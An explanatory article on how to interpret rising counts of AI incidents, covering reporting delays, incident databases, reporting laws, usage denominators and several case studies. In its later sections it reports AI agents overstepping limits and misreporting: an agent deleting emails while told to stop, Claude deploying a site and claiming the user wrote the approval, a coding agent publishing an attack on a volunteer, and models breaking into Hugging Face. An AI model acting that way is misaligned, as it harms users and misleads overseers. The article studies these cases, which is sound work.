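Event dates are much better than entry dates, though some are rough. Two entries in the batch are dated January 1, 2020, which looks like a placeholder. Another gives a single date in July 2026 for a four-year catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager.

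### Estimating the entries still to come

The batch also changes the yearly totals, because the database assigns incidents to the year they happened. The 41 entries from 2025 would raise that year's total from 362 to 403, and the four from 2024 would raise that year's from 233 to 237. Three months of editing in 2026 would alone raise the growth between 2024 and 2025 from 55% to 70%. Stanford HAI notes that the database keeps updating earlier years, so Stanford HAI's totals may not match the current ones.

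*Reporting delays* make incident counts for recent periods look low until the late entries arrive. If delays are fairly stable, an analyst can use past ones to estimate how many entries are still missing. Epidemiologists call this *nowcasting*.

Take an invented database that eventually recorded 200 incidents from an earlier year. The editors had entered 80 of them (40%) by the end of the quarter in which they happened, 140 (70%) by the end of the next quarter, 180 (90%) a quarter later, and all 200 after one more. At the end of the current year, the analyst divides each quarter's count by the share that the editors have usually entered by that point:

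| Quarter of the event | Entered so far | Share usually entered by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| April to June | 90 | 90% | 100 |
| July to September | 77 | 70% | 110 |
| October to December | 48 | 40% | 120 |

The raw counts fall by half over the year, but the corrected counts rise by 20%. The last estimate is very uncertain. The 48 entries could easily have been 34 or 62 by the square-root rule, making the estimate 85 or 155. The method also assumes that the editors still work at their old speed. If they had already entered half of the last quarter's incidents instead of 40%, the estimate would be 96 and there would be no rise. A search like the one in Kosovo also disrupts the pattern of entries, because it adds old incidents that might otherwise never have entered the database.

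The AI Incident Database publishes downloadable snapshots of its data, so an analyst could build this table from real figures by counting the 2025 incidents in each one. It is easier to compare each year's count at the same age, such as the 2025 count in February 2026 with the 2024 count in February 2025. If Stanford's 233 dates from early 2025, the comparison with 362 is fair. If Stanford counted both years in early 2026, the 2024 count includes an extra year of late entries, and the true growth was probably higher than 55%.

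### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models instead of human editors to sort the news. It finds far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. According to Stanford HAI, the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor turns news articles into entries. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same story into one event. About 1,000 of these events a day have some link to AI. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards the ones that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (AI led to actual harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately,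 and the event takes the most common label. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to determine whether to merge them.

The process adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a scandal that stays in the news for weeks may produce several entries. This may have contributed to the peak in January, when newspapers around the world were covering the sexualized images that xAI's chatbot Grok made of real women and children, and each government's response was a new story.

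The monitor also changed its method in November 2024. Before then, it used an older kind of classifier and a broader definition. OECD's *Event Registry data* explains that the older definition included "deviations from expected performance" even without any harm, and treated a simple statistical credit score as AI. The OECD has been reclassifying the older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, any chart that spans November 2024, such as Stanford's chart of the monitor's figures from 2020 to early 2026, may contain a break caused by the change in method.

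The overall total is hard to interpret because it combines hazards with incidents. By late November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards. The newest entries included a warning from the Pope about AI in warfare, a bank's forecast of job losses, and a researcher's prediction of catastrophe by 2027. The models had labeled all three as hazards. That may fit the definition, but anyone who quotes the total as the number of harmful events is also counting speeches and forecasts.

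Stanford's monthly figures leave out hazards, but the "incident" label can still mislead. The OECD monitor's software classified a news story about another organization's statistics as a single AI incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, had counted more than 300 cases in July of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions, nearly twice as many as in June.

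The new entry makes the count either too high or too low. If the monitor already contained some of the 300 cases, the entry counts them again. If not, it counts hundreds of events as one. News about rising incident counts can also raise the monitor's own count, and news outlets can then report that increase.

The OECD tries to account for media attention by dividing incidents by all AI-related news events. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the monitor, reported that incidents were rising while this share remained stable. By November, the share had fallen, according to the monitor's front page.

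That is good evidence that much of the rise in the monitor's count follows the growth of AI news. But it does not show that AI is becoming safer, because the share also depends on everything else journalists write about AI. If a boom in product launches and investment doubles the amount of AI news while incidents rise by half, the share falls by a quarter. AI news may also have grown because more people are using AI, which would mean more incidents too. The share is more useful for comparing topics. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes and finds that some account for a growing share of the coverage and others for a shrinking one.

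### Sorting incidents with a language model

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity, and doesn't collect any of its own. The figures in Time on scams and discrimination come from this tool, so they depend on how well the model classifies the reports.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first test of how closely language models match experts when classifying incidents. Two experts independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and settled on one answer for each rating. The researchers compared the ratings from eight models with these answers. They also compared the experts' original ratings with each other to see how much agreement was realistic.

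The experts often disagreed about severity. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models did at least as well against the experts' joint answers, but that is a low score to match. So even if a model were as good as an expert, someone would need to check by hand a chart showing that severe incidents had doubled.

The models had the most trouble with the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other on all five kinds of classification. However, the researchers tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to write them. Ten incidents also give only a rough estimate, since a model that agrees with the experts on nine of them could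 have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

MIT calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one, with some incidents held back for testing. It will also reclassify the entire database with the improved model and instructions. This avoids a break in the series but could change past figures for every category. Someone who compares a chart saved before the update with one made afterwards could mistake the reclassification for a real trend.

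### What happens when reporting becomes a duty

Companies know about many incidents that never reach the news, but they have good reasons not to disclose them. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's written record of harms can become evidence against it in court. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and says companies have not contributed to it in the way he had hoped.

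A legal duty to report can raise the count sharply even if the amount of harm stays the same. Suppose 1,000 reportable events happen every year and companies voluntarily report 5% of them, or 50. If a new law raises the share to 60%, the count jumps to 600. Companies that fear a fine may also report doubtful cases, which adds false positives. The count may keep rising for a year or two while companies learn the rules, so the first year under a new duty is a poor baseline.

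These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary; published in July 2025 |
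| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |

Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its reporting deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for this category have been postponed. When they begin, many more companies will have to report incidents, and European counts will probably jump.

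Published figures don't yet show the effect of these rules. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized totals every year from 2027. The EU doesn't appear to have published any counts.

California's first incident total may be tiny, because the law covers only the most serious events. For example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, according to the National Law Review. State officials said that even the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

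The definition of a reportable incident may also change soon. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from California's governor, announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting. If the threshold were lowered to cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in, new totals would not be directly comparable with earlier ones. The state could allow comparison by also publishing a total under the old definition.

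Members of the public can also file reports through California's portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so a burst of publicity could bring in many reports that companies didn't make. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If companies have to report the same incident in several states, adding the states' totals will count it more than once.

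California's law requires each report to give the date of the incident, according to the statute text on Counsel Stack. This makes it easier to tell a real rise in incidents from a rise in reports caused by the law. The state could publish counts by incident date and show how many reports concern incidents that companies found late. If the reporting duty caused a jump, reports should rise soon after it takes effect, mainly from the companies and about the harms the law covers. A similar rise in places without such a law would point to another cause.

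### Why a flat count is no reassurance

Ignoring rising incident counts would be unreasonable because the databases miss most incidents. Harm can also grow without any visible rise in the count. If a database records 2% of incidents one year and 1.3% the next, a 50% increase in incidents leaves its count almost unchanged.

The share of incidents that get counted can fall for several reasons. Journalists lose interest in familiar stories, and the hundredth deepfake scam may get no coverage even if it costs the victim as much as the first. Atherton told Time that present harms should not become "part of the background noise". Editors can also run out of time. If they can process 50 incidents a month, they will add 50 whether people submit 60 or 120, and the extra submissions will appear only in the backlog.

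Stanford HAI says that the AI Incident Database's coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Before Atherton searched Kosovo's press, a reader could have taken the lack of entries to mean that few incidents were happening there. Other small countries may also appear to have few incidents only because nobody has searched their press.

An incident count also shows little about the size of each incident. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was making 6,700 sexualized images an hour in early 2026. A database could record all of those images as one incident, just as it could record one fake photo of an escaped wolf that misled authorities in a South Korean city.

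An analyst can estimate how many incidents the databases miss by comparing two of them. Suppose one contains 100 incidents from a certain month, another contains 80, and 20 appear in both. The second database then includes 20% of the incidents in the first. If it includes the same share of all incidents, its 80 entries imply a total of 400, so the first database contains only a quarter of them. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two databases find incidents independently, but both rely on the news. They are likely to include the same widely covered incidents, and they will both miss any that no journalist covered, so the true total would probably be well above 400.

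## Did usage grow, or did the mix of users change?

A complete record of AI incidents would not show whether AI had become more dangerous, because judging that also requires knowing exposure, or how much AI is used. A company can measure exposure in accounts, active users, messages, tokens or agent runs, and these grow at different speeds. Accounts accumulate even when their owners stop using them, and a coding agent can use more tokens in a day than a casual user does in months.

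In an invented example, a company's misuse flags triple in a year, from 1,000 to 3,000:

| Unit of exposure | Growth factor | Change in flags per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | 1.5 | +100% |
| Weekly active users | 2 | +50% |
| Messages | 3 | 0% |
| Tokens | 6 | −50% |
| Agent runs | 10 | −70% |

All five rates are correct, so a critic and the company could both be truthful if the critic said that misuse per account had doubled and the company replied that misuse per token had halved.

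In real cases, the choice of unit can matter even more. In September 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using Claude's answers to improve Alibaba's own models, which Anthropic's terms forbid. According to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to these operators. At the peak, just over 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. Banning all these accounts would hardly change Anthropic's count of banned accounts, but a count of exchanges that broke the rules would rise by more than 151 million.

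The best unit to divide by is usually the one in which the event could happen. Scam messages can be counted per conversation. When agents delete files against instructions, the deletions can be counted per agent run or, better still, per action. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks, so it makes more sense to measure it per user.

Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, tested claims of a surge in online child exploitation by comparing the growth in CyberTipline reports with the growth in social media accounts. Reports had risen in a roughly straight line for a decade, and Grimm concluded that growth in accounts was the main reason, which contradicts the common claim of an "explosion". The pandemic, which many experts had blamed, had no statistically relevant effect on the number of reports.

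This explanation is plausible, especially as Meta filed more than 84% of all reports every year from 2019. But any two series that rise steadily will correlate, even if neither affects the other. The evidence would be stronger if reports grew fastest on the platforms that gained the most users, or slowed when sign-ups did.

### A rise with no change in any group

Even after dividing by the right unit, the overall rate can change if a service has several kinds of use with different rates and the mix of uses shifts. Suppose a company's detector flags 1 in 10,000 chat sessions and 10 in 10,000 sessions with coding agents. At first, agents make up 10% of sessions, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 per 10,000. A year later, the rate for each kind of session is the same, but agents make up 40% of sessions, so the overall rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10, or 4.6 per 10,000.

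The overall rate has more than doubled although neither group's rate has changed. If total traffic also doubled, from 10 million sessions to 20 million, the number of flags would rise from 1,900 to 9,200, 4.8 times as many. Even if both groups' rates had fallen by a fifth, the overall rate would still have risen from 1.9 to about 3.7.

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published what has become the standard way to separate the two effects:

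change in overall rate = mix effect + within-group effect

mix effect = sum over groups of (change in share × average rate)

within-group effect = sum over groups of (change in rate × average share)

Each average is the midpoint between the earlier and later values. In the example, the mix effect is −0.3 × 1 for chat and +0.3 × 10 for agents, or 2.7 in total, which is the entire rise from 1.9 to 4.6.

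Now suppose that the agents' rate also rose, from 10 to 14 per 10,000. The overall rate would reach 6.2, an increase of 4.3:

| | Change in share | Average rate | Mix effect | Change in rate | Average share | Within-group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Agents | +0.3 | 12 | +3.6 | +4 | 0.25 | +1.0 |
| Total | | | +3.3 | | | +1.0 |

About three quarters of the increase comes from the change in the mix of users. Kitagawa used averages because the answer otherwise depends on which change the analyst applies first. The higher agent rate adds 0.4 with the old shares and 1.6 with the new shares, which averages to 1.0.

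The split between mix and within-group effects also depends on how the analyst defines the groups. Suppose one group includes both agents that browse the web and agents that only write code, and the browsing agents have a higher rate. If browsing becomes more popular, the group's rate will rise, and the table will show this as a within-group effect. If the analyst put the two kinds of agent in separate groups, the same change would appear as a mix effect.

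Counting flags per step instead of per session can remove the effect of a mix shift. Suppose an average chat has 5 steps and an average agent session has 50. Then both groups have 0.2 flags per 10,000 steps, and so does the whole service, before and after the mix changes. Agents in this example are ten times as risky per session only because their sessions have ten times as many steps.

A change in the mix of users can still be harmful. The 9,200 flagged sessions are as real as the 1,900 were, and the company may have caused the change itself by promoting its agents. But it calls for a different remedy, because if agent sessions have always been flagged at this rate, looking for a recent flaw in the chatbot would waste time.

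### OpenAI's reports to the CyberTipline

OpenAI filed 75,027 reports with the CyberTipline in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, a rise of 69%. The rise isn't seasonal, because both figures cover January to June.

The number of images, videos and other pieces of content in these reports also rose by 69%, from 74,559 to 126,226, so OpenAI splitting the same material across more reports can't alone explain the increase. Repeats could still account for some of it, because both totals include them.

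OpenAI publishes no measure of usage next to these figures, but an analyst can calculate how much usage would have to grow to explain them. If usage rose by 69%, the rate was flat. If it rose by less, either the rate went up or OpenAI detected or reported a larger share of cases. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, but that date falls between the two periods, so the figure doesn't show how much usage grew from one to the other.

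The number of weekly users may also be the wrong denominator. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company checks uploaded files with hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization. It reports both uploads of abuse material and requests for it. The natural denominator for uploads is the number of files users upload, which could grow much faster than the number of users if ChatGPT became better at working with images. The natural denominator for requests is the number of messages, so a total that combines uploads and requests has no single correct denominator.

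The number of reports isn't the number of offenders either, because OpenAI bans the accounts involved and some users come back with new ones. OpenAI also describes newer kinds of abuse, such as uploading an abuse image and asking for a detailed description of it, but gives no numbers for these, so an analyst can't tell whether one kind of use accounts for most of the rise.

A jump may also appear because a company miscounted its reports, which is easy to check against NCMEC's separate count of what it received from each company. Grimm made this comparison for seven companies and treated differences of less than 1% as normal. About half of the organizations in the study published either no data or data with severe quality problems.

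Later figures may be harder to compare with earlier ones. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool, along with measures that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help. The tool could increase reports if OpenAI uses it on its own services, while the interruptions could reduce them.

### Anthropic's banned accounts

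Anthropic has published comparable figures for four half-years, which allow more checks:

| | July–Dec 2024 | Jan–June 2025 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.3 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Successful appeals | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
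| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Child-safety reporting to NCMEC | 421 pieces of content | 613 pieces of content | 5,005 pieces of content | 15,079 reports |

The sixteenfold rise in bans from early 2025 to early 2026 starts from the lowest point in the series. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the half-year before early 2025, and the rise from that figure is about tenfold. Most of the rise came between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, when bans grew almost eightfold.

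A change in the stated grounds for bans can't explain that jump. Anthropic had already listed the wider grounds, including its Supported Region Policy, in the report for the second half of 2025, when it banned 1.45 million accounts. It may have started applying one of those grounds much more strictly in 2026, but that would be a change in detection or enforcement.

Growth in usage can't explain the whole series either. If it were the only cause, bans and child-safety reports should have grown at about the same rate. Instead, bans fell by 37% in the first half of 2025 while the content reported to NCMEC rose by 46%. In the second half of 2025, bans doubled and reported content rose eightfold. In early 2026, bans rose far more than child-safety reports.

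Growth in usage may still explain part of the latest jump in bans. Dividing bans by the number of new accounts would be the most useful check, because Anthropic may ban many fake accounts before they count as active users. Anthropic does not publish that number or any other measure of usage alongside its ban figures, and it gives no reason for the rise.

The rise of about 10 million bans may have come from a few operators who open accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. If Anthropic banned all of them every week and the operator replaced them each time, that network would produce 520,000 bans in half a year. Nineteen such networks would produce the entire rise.

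The appeals are some evidence that account networks don't fully explain the rise in bans. If the 10 million additional accounts had belonged to networks that never appealed, appeals would have stayed near 52,000, or about 0.5 per 100 bans. Instead, they rose almost as fast as the bans. Operators could automate appeals too, but the share of successful appeals also tripled, and Anthropic granted 42,000 of them. This pattern would fit a broader crackdown that also caught ordinary users, or a more generous review of appeals.

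Mistaken bans probably explain little of the jump. People Anthropic banned by mistake have more reason to appeal than fraudsters do, so the share of mistakes among all bans is probably lower than the 10.6% among appeals. Even if 10.6% of all bans were mistakes, about 10.2 million correct ones would remain, more than seven times as many as in the previous half-year.

Anthropic's child-safety figures changed units in 2026, from pieces of content to reports. At OpenAI the two numbers are almost equal, and if Anthropic's are similar, the change of unit matters little. The new classifier for uncatalogued images doesn't explain much of the increase. Anthropic attributes 2,018 of the 15,079 reports to the classifier and 12,614 to hash matching. Hash matching was the only method Anthropic described in early 2025, when it reported 613 pieces of content, so the hash-matching figure alone rose about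 twentyfold in a year.

The remaining possible causes are more uploads, a higher share of illegal images among them, or better hash matching. Hash matching can improve without new software, because a longer list of fingerprints allows more matches. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies. Anthropic could separate these causes by publishing how many files it scanned and how many matches an older list would have found.

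### Did Claude's conversations become more disempowering?

Companies can also study how usage has changed by classifying the content of conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgments or important personal decisions. They call this risk *disempowerment potential*. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or writing every message a user sends to a romantic partner.

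In one study, researchers classified 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Potential problems of any kind rated moderate or severe were much more common and varied by topic, from about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle to less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so even a modest shift from coding to personal topics would raise the overall rate.

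Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the longer trend using a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice also increased that summer, then fell toward the end of the year.

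The researchers applied the same classifier and instructions to every month, so a change in detection method can't explain the rise. They also checked whether the mix of topics had changed. High-risk topics did become more common among the rated conversations, but the rates within those topics rose too, so the change in topics can't be the only cause.

Users also showed more signs of vulnerability, such as distress or isolation. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between three explanations. People may have become more vulnerable, though the researchers think this is unlikely to produce such a clear trend. They may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. Or a different mix of people may have been rating conversations.

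The third explanation could produce a rise even if disempowerment potential became no more common in Claude's conversations as a whole. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month. Half of the ratings are complaints that Claude failed at a task, and another 200 are for conversations that show disempowerment potential. If a better model then halves the complaints, only 7,500 conversations are rated, and the share showing disempowerment potential rises from 2% to 2.7%. The same thing can happen within each topic, so the rise within high-risk topics doesn't rule this explanation out.

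Changes in Claude itself may also explain the increase, which roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But the increase built up over several months, while a change in the model's behavior should appear as soon as people start using the new model. A new model can also attract different users or change how existing users behave, and these effects would take longer to appear.

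Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. If satisfied users became more likely to leave a rating during 2025, such conversations would have become more common in the sample even if their share of actual usage had not changed.

The rise in the rated conversations is therefore fairly good evidence that something changed in them, but weak evidence about Claude's conversations in general. The researchers drew the December sample at random from ordinary traffic, so it doesn't have this problem. If Anthropic took a similar sample every few months and ran the same classifier, it could measure the trend without relying on who leaves ratings. It should not compare the December sample directly with the rated conversations, because the difference in how they were selected could look like a sudden rise or fall.

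### Does dividing by usage hide harm?

One objection to relying on rates is that they don't show how much harm people suffer in total. A person who loses their savings to a scam is no better off because the chatbot also answered a billion harmless questions. Total harm can also grow while the rate falls, as in the self-harm estimates by Mengesha and colleagues.

The objection holds for many decisions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Suppose the company cuts that rate by a third while usage doubles. The chatbot is safer per conversation, but the number of such conversations rises to about 101,000 a day. A mental health service that has to help the people affected should plan for a third more people.

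Growth in accounts also adds work for tip lines, because someone has to read the reports whether or not the rate per account has changed. Grimm argues that growth in accounts explains most of the growth in CyberTipline reports, but also warns that the number of reports is close to overwhelming NCMEC.

A rate is more useful than a total to a school choosing between two chatbots, because totals would make the more popular one look more dangerous. A company's total could also fall without making anyone safer, if its users moved to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

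Companies have an incentive to choose a denominator that makes misuse look rare, and it is easy to lower a rate by adding users. If a company gives free access to millions of people who ask one question a week, its misuse rate per user will fall even if every fraudster stays. Publishing separate rates for free users, paying users and agents would prevent most of this distortion.

Many victims never use the AI system used to harm them, so usage is the wrong denominator for their risk. When people use image generators to make sexual images of schoolchildren, the average child's risk is the number of victims divided by the number of schoolchildren, which hardly changes from year to year. If the number of victims doubles while use of the generators triples, the average child's risk doubles, even though the number of victims per use falls by a third.

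## What would show that the rise is real?

Once an analyst has divided out growth in usage, detection and reporting, whatever remains looks like a higher event rate. But the remainder also contains every error in the other estimates. If detection doubled and the analyst assumed it had grown by half, the event rate will seem to have risen by a third when it hasn't changed. To show that a rise is real, an analyst needs positive evidence, meaning patterns that a real increase would usually produce and an artifact usually wouldn't:

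| A real rise usually... | An artifact usually... |
|---|---|
| appears in several sources with different biases | appears in one source, or in several that share a bias |
| exceeds the growth of a comparison series under the same reporting pressure | raises the comparison series too |
| appears in counts by event date | appears mainly in counts by discovery or entry date |
| is largest where the proposed cause acts | affects every group at once |
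| leaves average severity the same or higher | adds mostly minor cases, so average severity falls |

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose a source's figure doubles 80% of the time when the rise is real and 20% of the time when it is an artifact. One doubling then favors a real rise by 4 to 1, and doublings in two independent sources favor it by 16 to 1. If both sources rely on the same news coverage, the second adds almost nothing. The OECD monitor's entry about the Loss of Control Observatory's July count adds nothing at all, because it repeats the same number.

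A good comparison series is affected by publicity but not by the proposed cause. For reports of AI-assisted scams, it could be reports of all other scams to the same hotline. If reports of AI scams triple while the others grow by half, AI scam reports have doubled relative to the others, and a general increase in willingness to report scams can't explain that doubling. The comparison works less well if fraudsters switch from old methods to AI, because reports of other scams then fall, which exaggerates the difference.

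Severity is the weakest of the five tests. If AI makes petty fraud easier, average severity falls even though the rise is real. A new duty to report only the most serious incidents would raise the average severity of reported cases even if misuse itself had not changed.

### Interrupted time series

When an analyst knows the date on which a supposed cause began, the standard method is an *interrupted time series*. The analyst fits a trend to the counts before that date, extends it, and measures how far the later counts depart from it:

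count(t) = a + b × t + c × after(t) + d × after(t) × (t − T) + error

T is the date of the interruption, and after(t) is 0 before T and 1 from T on. The starting level is a and the existing trend is b. The two numbers of interest are c, the sudden jump at T, and d, the change in slope afterwards.

Suppose a company's weekly misuse flags rise by 2 a week for 20 weeks, from 102 to 140. The company then releases a new agent, and flags average 171 over the next ten weeks. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have averaged 151, so the release accounts for at most 20 flags a week, or 13% above the trend. Comparing 171 with the earlier 20-week average of 121 gives a rise of 41%, but that includes the growth expected from the earlier trend.

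The interruption may account for less of the jump than the method estimates, because the method attributes to it anything else that changed at the same time. The Census Bureau's new question about business functions, for example, would produce a seven-point jump on exactly the date being tested. Seasonal patterns cause the same problem, and so does announcing a change weeks in advance, since people may respond early. Neighboring weeks also tend to resemble each other, so 20 weeks of data contain less information than 20 independent observations, and ordinary regression will underestimate the margin of error.

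Choosing the event date after looking at the chart is a serious mistake, because a product launch falls near almost any jump. The analyst should name the date and the expected pattern before looking at the chart, then run the same analysis on a comparison series that the event should not have affected. If both series jump, the cause is probably something they share rather than the event.

### Grok's image edits

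An unusually clear case of a real rise began in late December 2025, when X let users edit pictures on the platform in one click with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Many users asked it to undress women, and Grok posted the results publicly. According to the New York Times, which used data from an analytics company, Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after that, about 14 times as many. X restricted the feature to paying users around January 9, and the number of images dropped sharply.

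Changes in reporting can't explain the rise, because the analytics company counted what a single account posted. The count also began rising when the feature appeared and fell when X restricted it, which is much less likely to be a coincidence than a single jump. Elon Musk contributed to the rise too, by posting a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on December 31, which drew attention to what the tool could do. That publicity led people to make more images, not just to report more of them.

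How many of the images were sexualized is less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, classified a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and scaled up the result. The three best-known estimates compare as follows:

| Source | Period | Sexualized images | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate Booth cites | One day in early January | about 160,000 | 6,700 |
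| New York Times | 9 days | at least 1.8 million, of women | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | 3 million, of women, men and children | 11,400 |

Sampling error hardly matters for the largest estimate. A sample of 20,000 gives a margin of about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images, so the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million must come mostly from different definitions and periods. Sampling error matters more for the center's estimate that 23,000 images appeared to show children, because that implies only about 100 such images in the sample. By the square-root rule, the true number could be from about 18,000 to 28,000.

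The center did not consider users' prompts, so its total doesn't show how many images altered a real person's photo without consent. All three estimates also leave out images that users made privately. But even the lowest estimate implies a very large number of images for a tool that had posted only about 1,400 images of any kind an hour before the surge.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

Few cases have such a clean count. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches X for screenshots and shared chat links to find incidents that news databases miss. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the observatory works and what it found between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

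The count covers *scheming*, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, and "scheming-related" behavior, such as openly disobeying an instruction. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Claude wrote a message approving a website's deployment, deployed the site, and then claimed that the user had written the message.

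The search collects posts that mention AI, contain either a word related to scheming or an expression of alarm, and include an image or a chat link. A cheap language model then discards clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores each remaining post from 0 to 9. Finally, software and manual checks merge posts about the same incident, such as the 112 posts about the email deletion.

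| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Reports that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Credible reports, scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Distinct incidents | 698 |

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that makes a scheming-related explanation more likely than an ordinary error, though the evidence may be partial or the behavior minor. An incident that scores 7 should worry a skeptical expert. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, a coding agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to the software library matplotlib.

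To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared nine models' scores with the experts' agreed scores. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which, as MIT explains, penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with their consensus was 0.77.

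That is a good result, but we can't infer much from it about how many of the 698 incidents are false positives. The researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behavior, whereas only about one in 200 reports that passed the first screening scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 0.2% of the reports, about 370 of the 895 credible ones would be mistakes, and a test with 52 posts could easily miss an error rate that low. The researchers also chose the model because it did best on those same posts, so its score on them somewhat overstates its accuracy.

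False positives are a bigger problem for the total than for the trend. At a constant error rate, they would grow only as fast as the reports did, and the incidents grew much faster:

| | Oct 12 – Nov 12 | Feb 9 – Mar 12 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |
| Reports that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
| Posts mentioning AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |

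### What the comparison rules out

The two comparison series come from the same platform and months. Incidents per report nearly tripled. If people on X had only become more interested in scheming or more hostile to AI, incidents should have grown about as fast as the other posts. A change of detector can't explain the increase either, since the researchers scored the whole period with one model.

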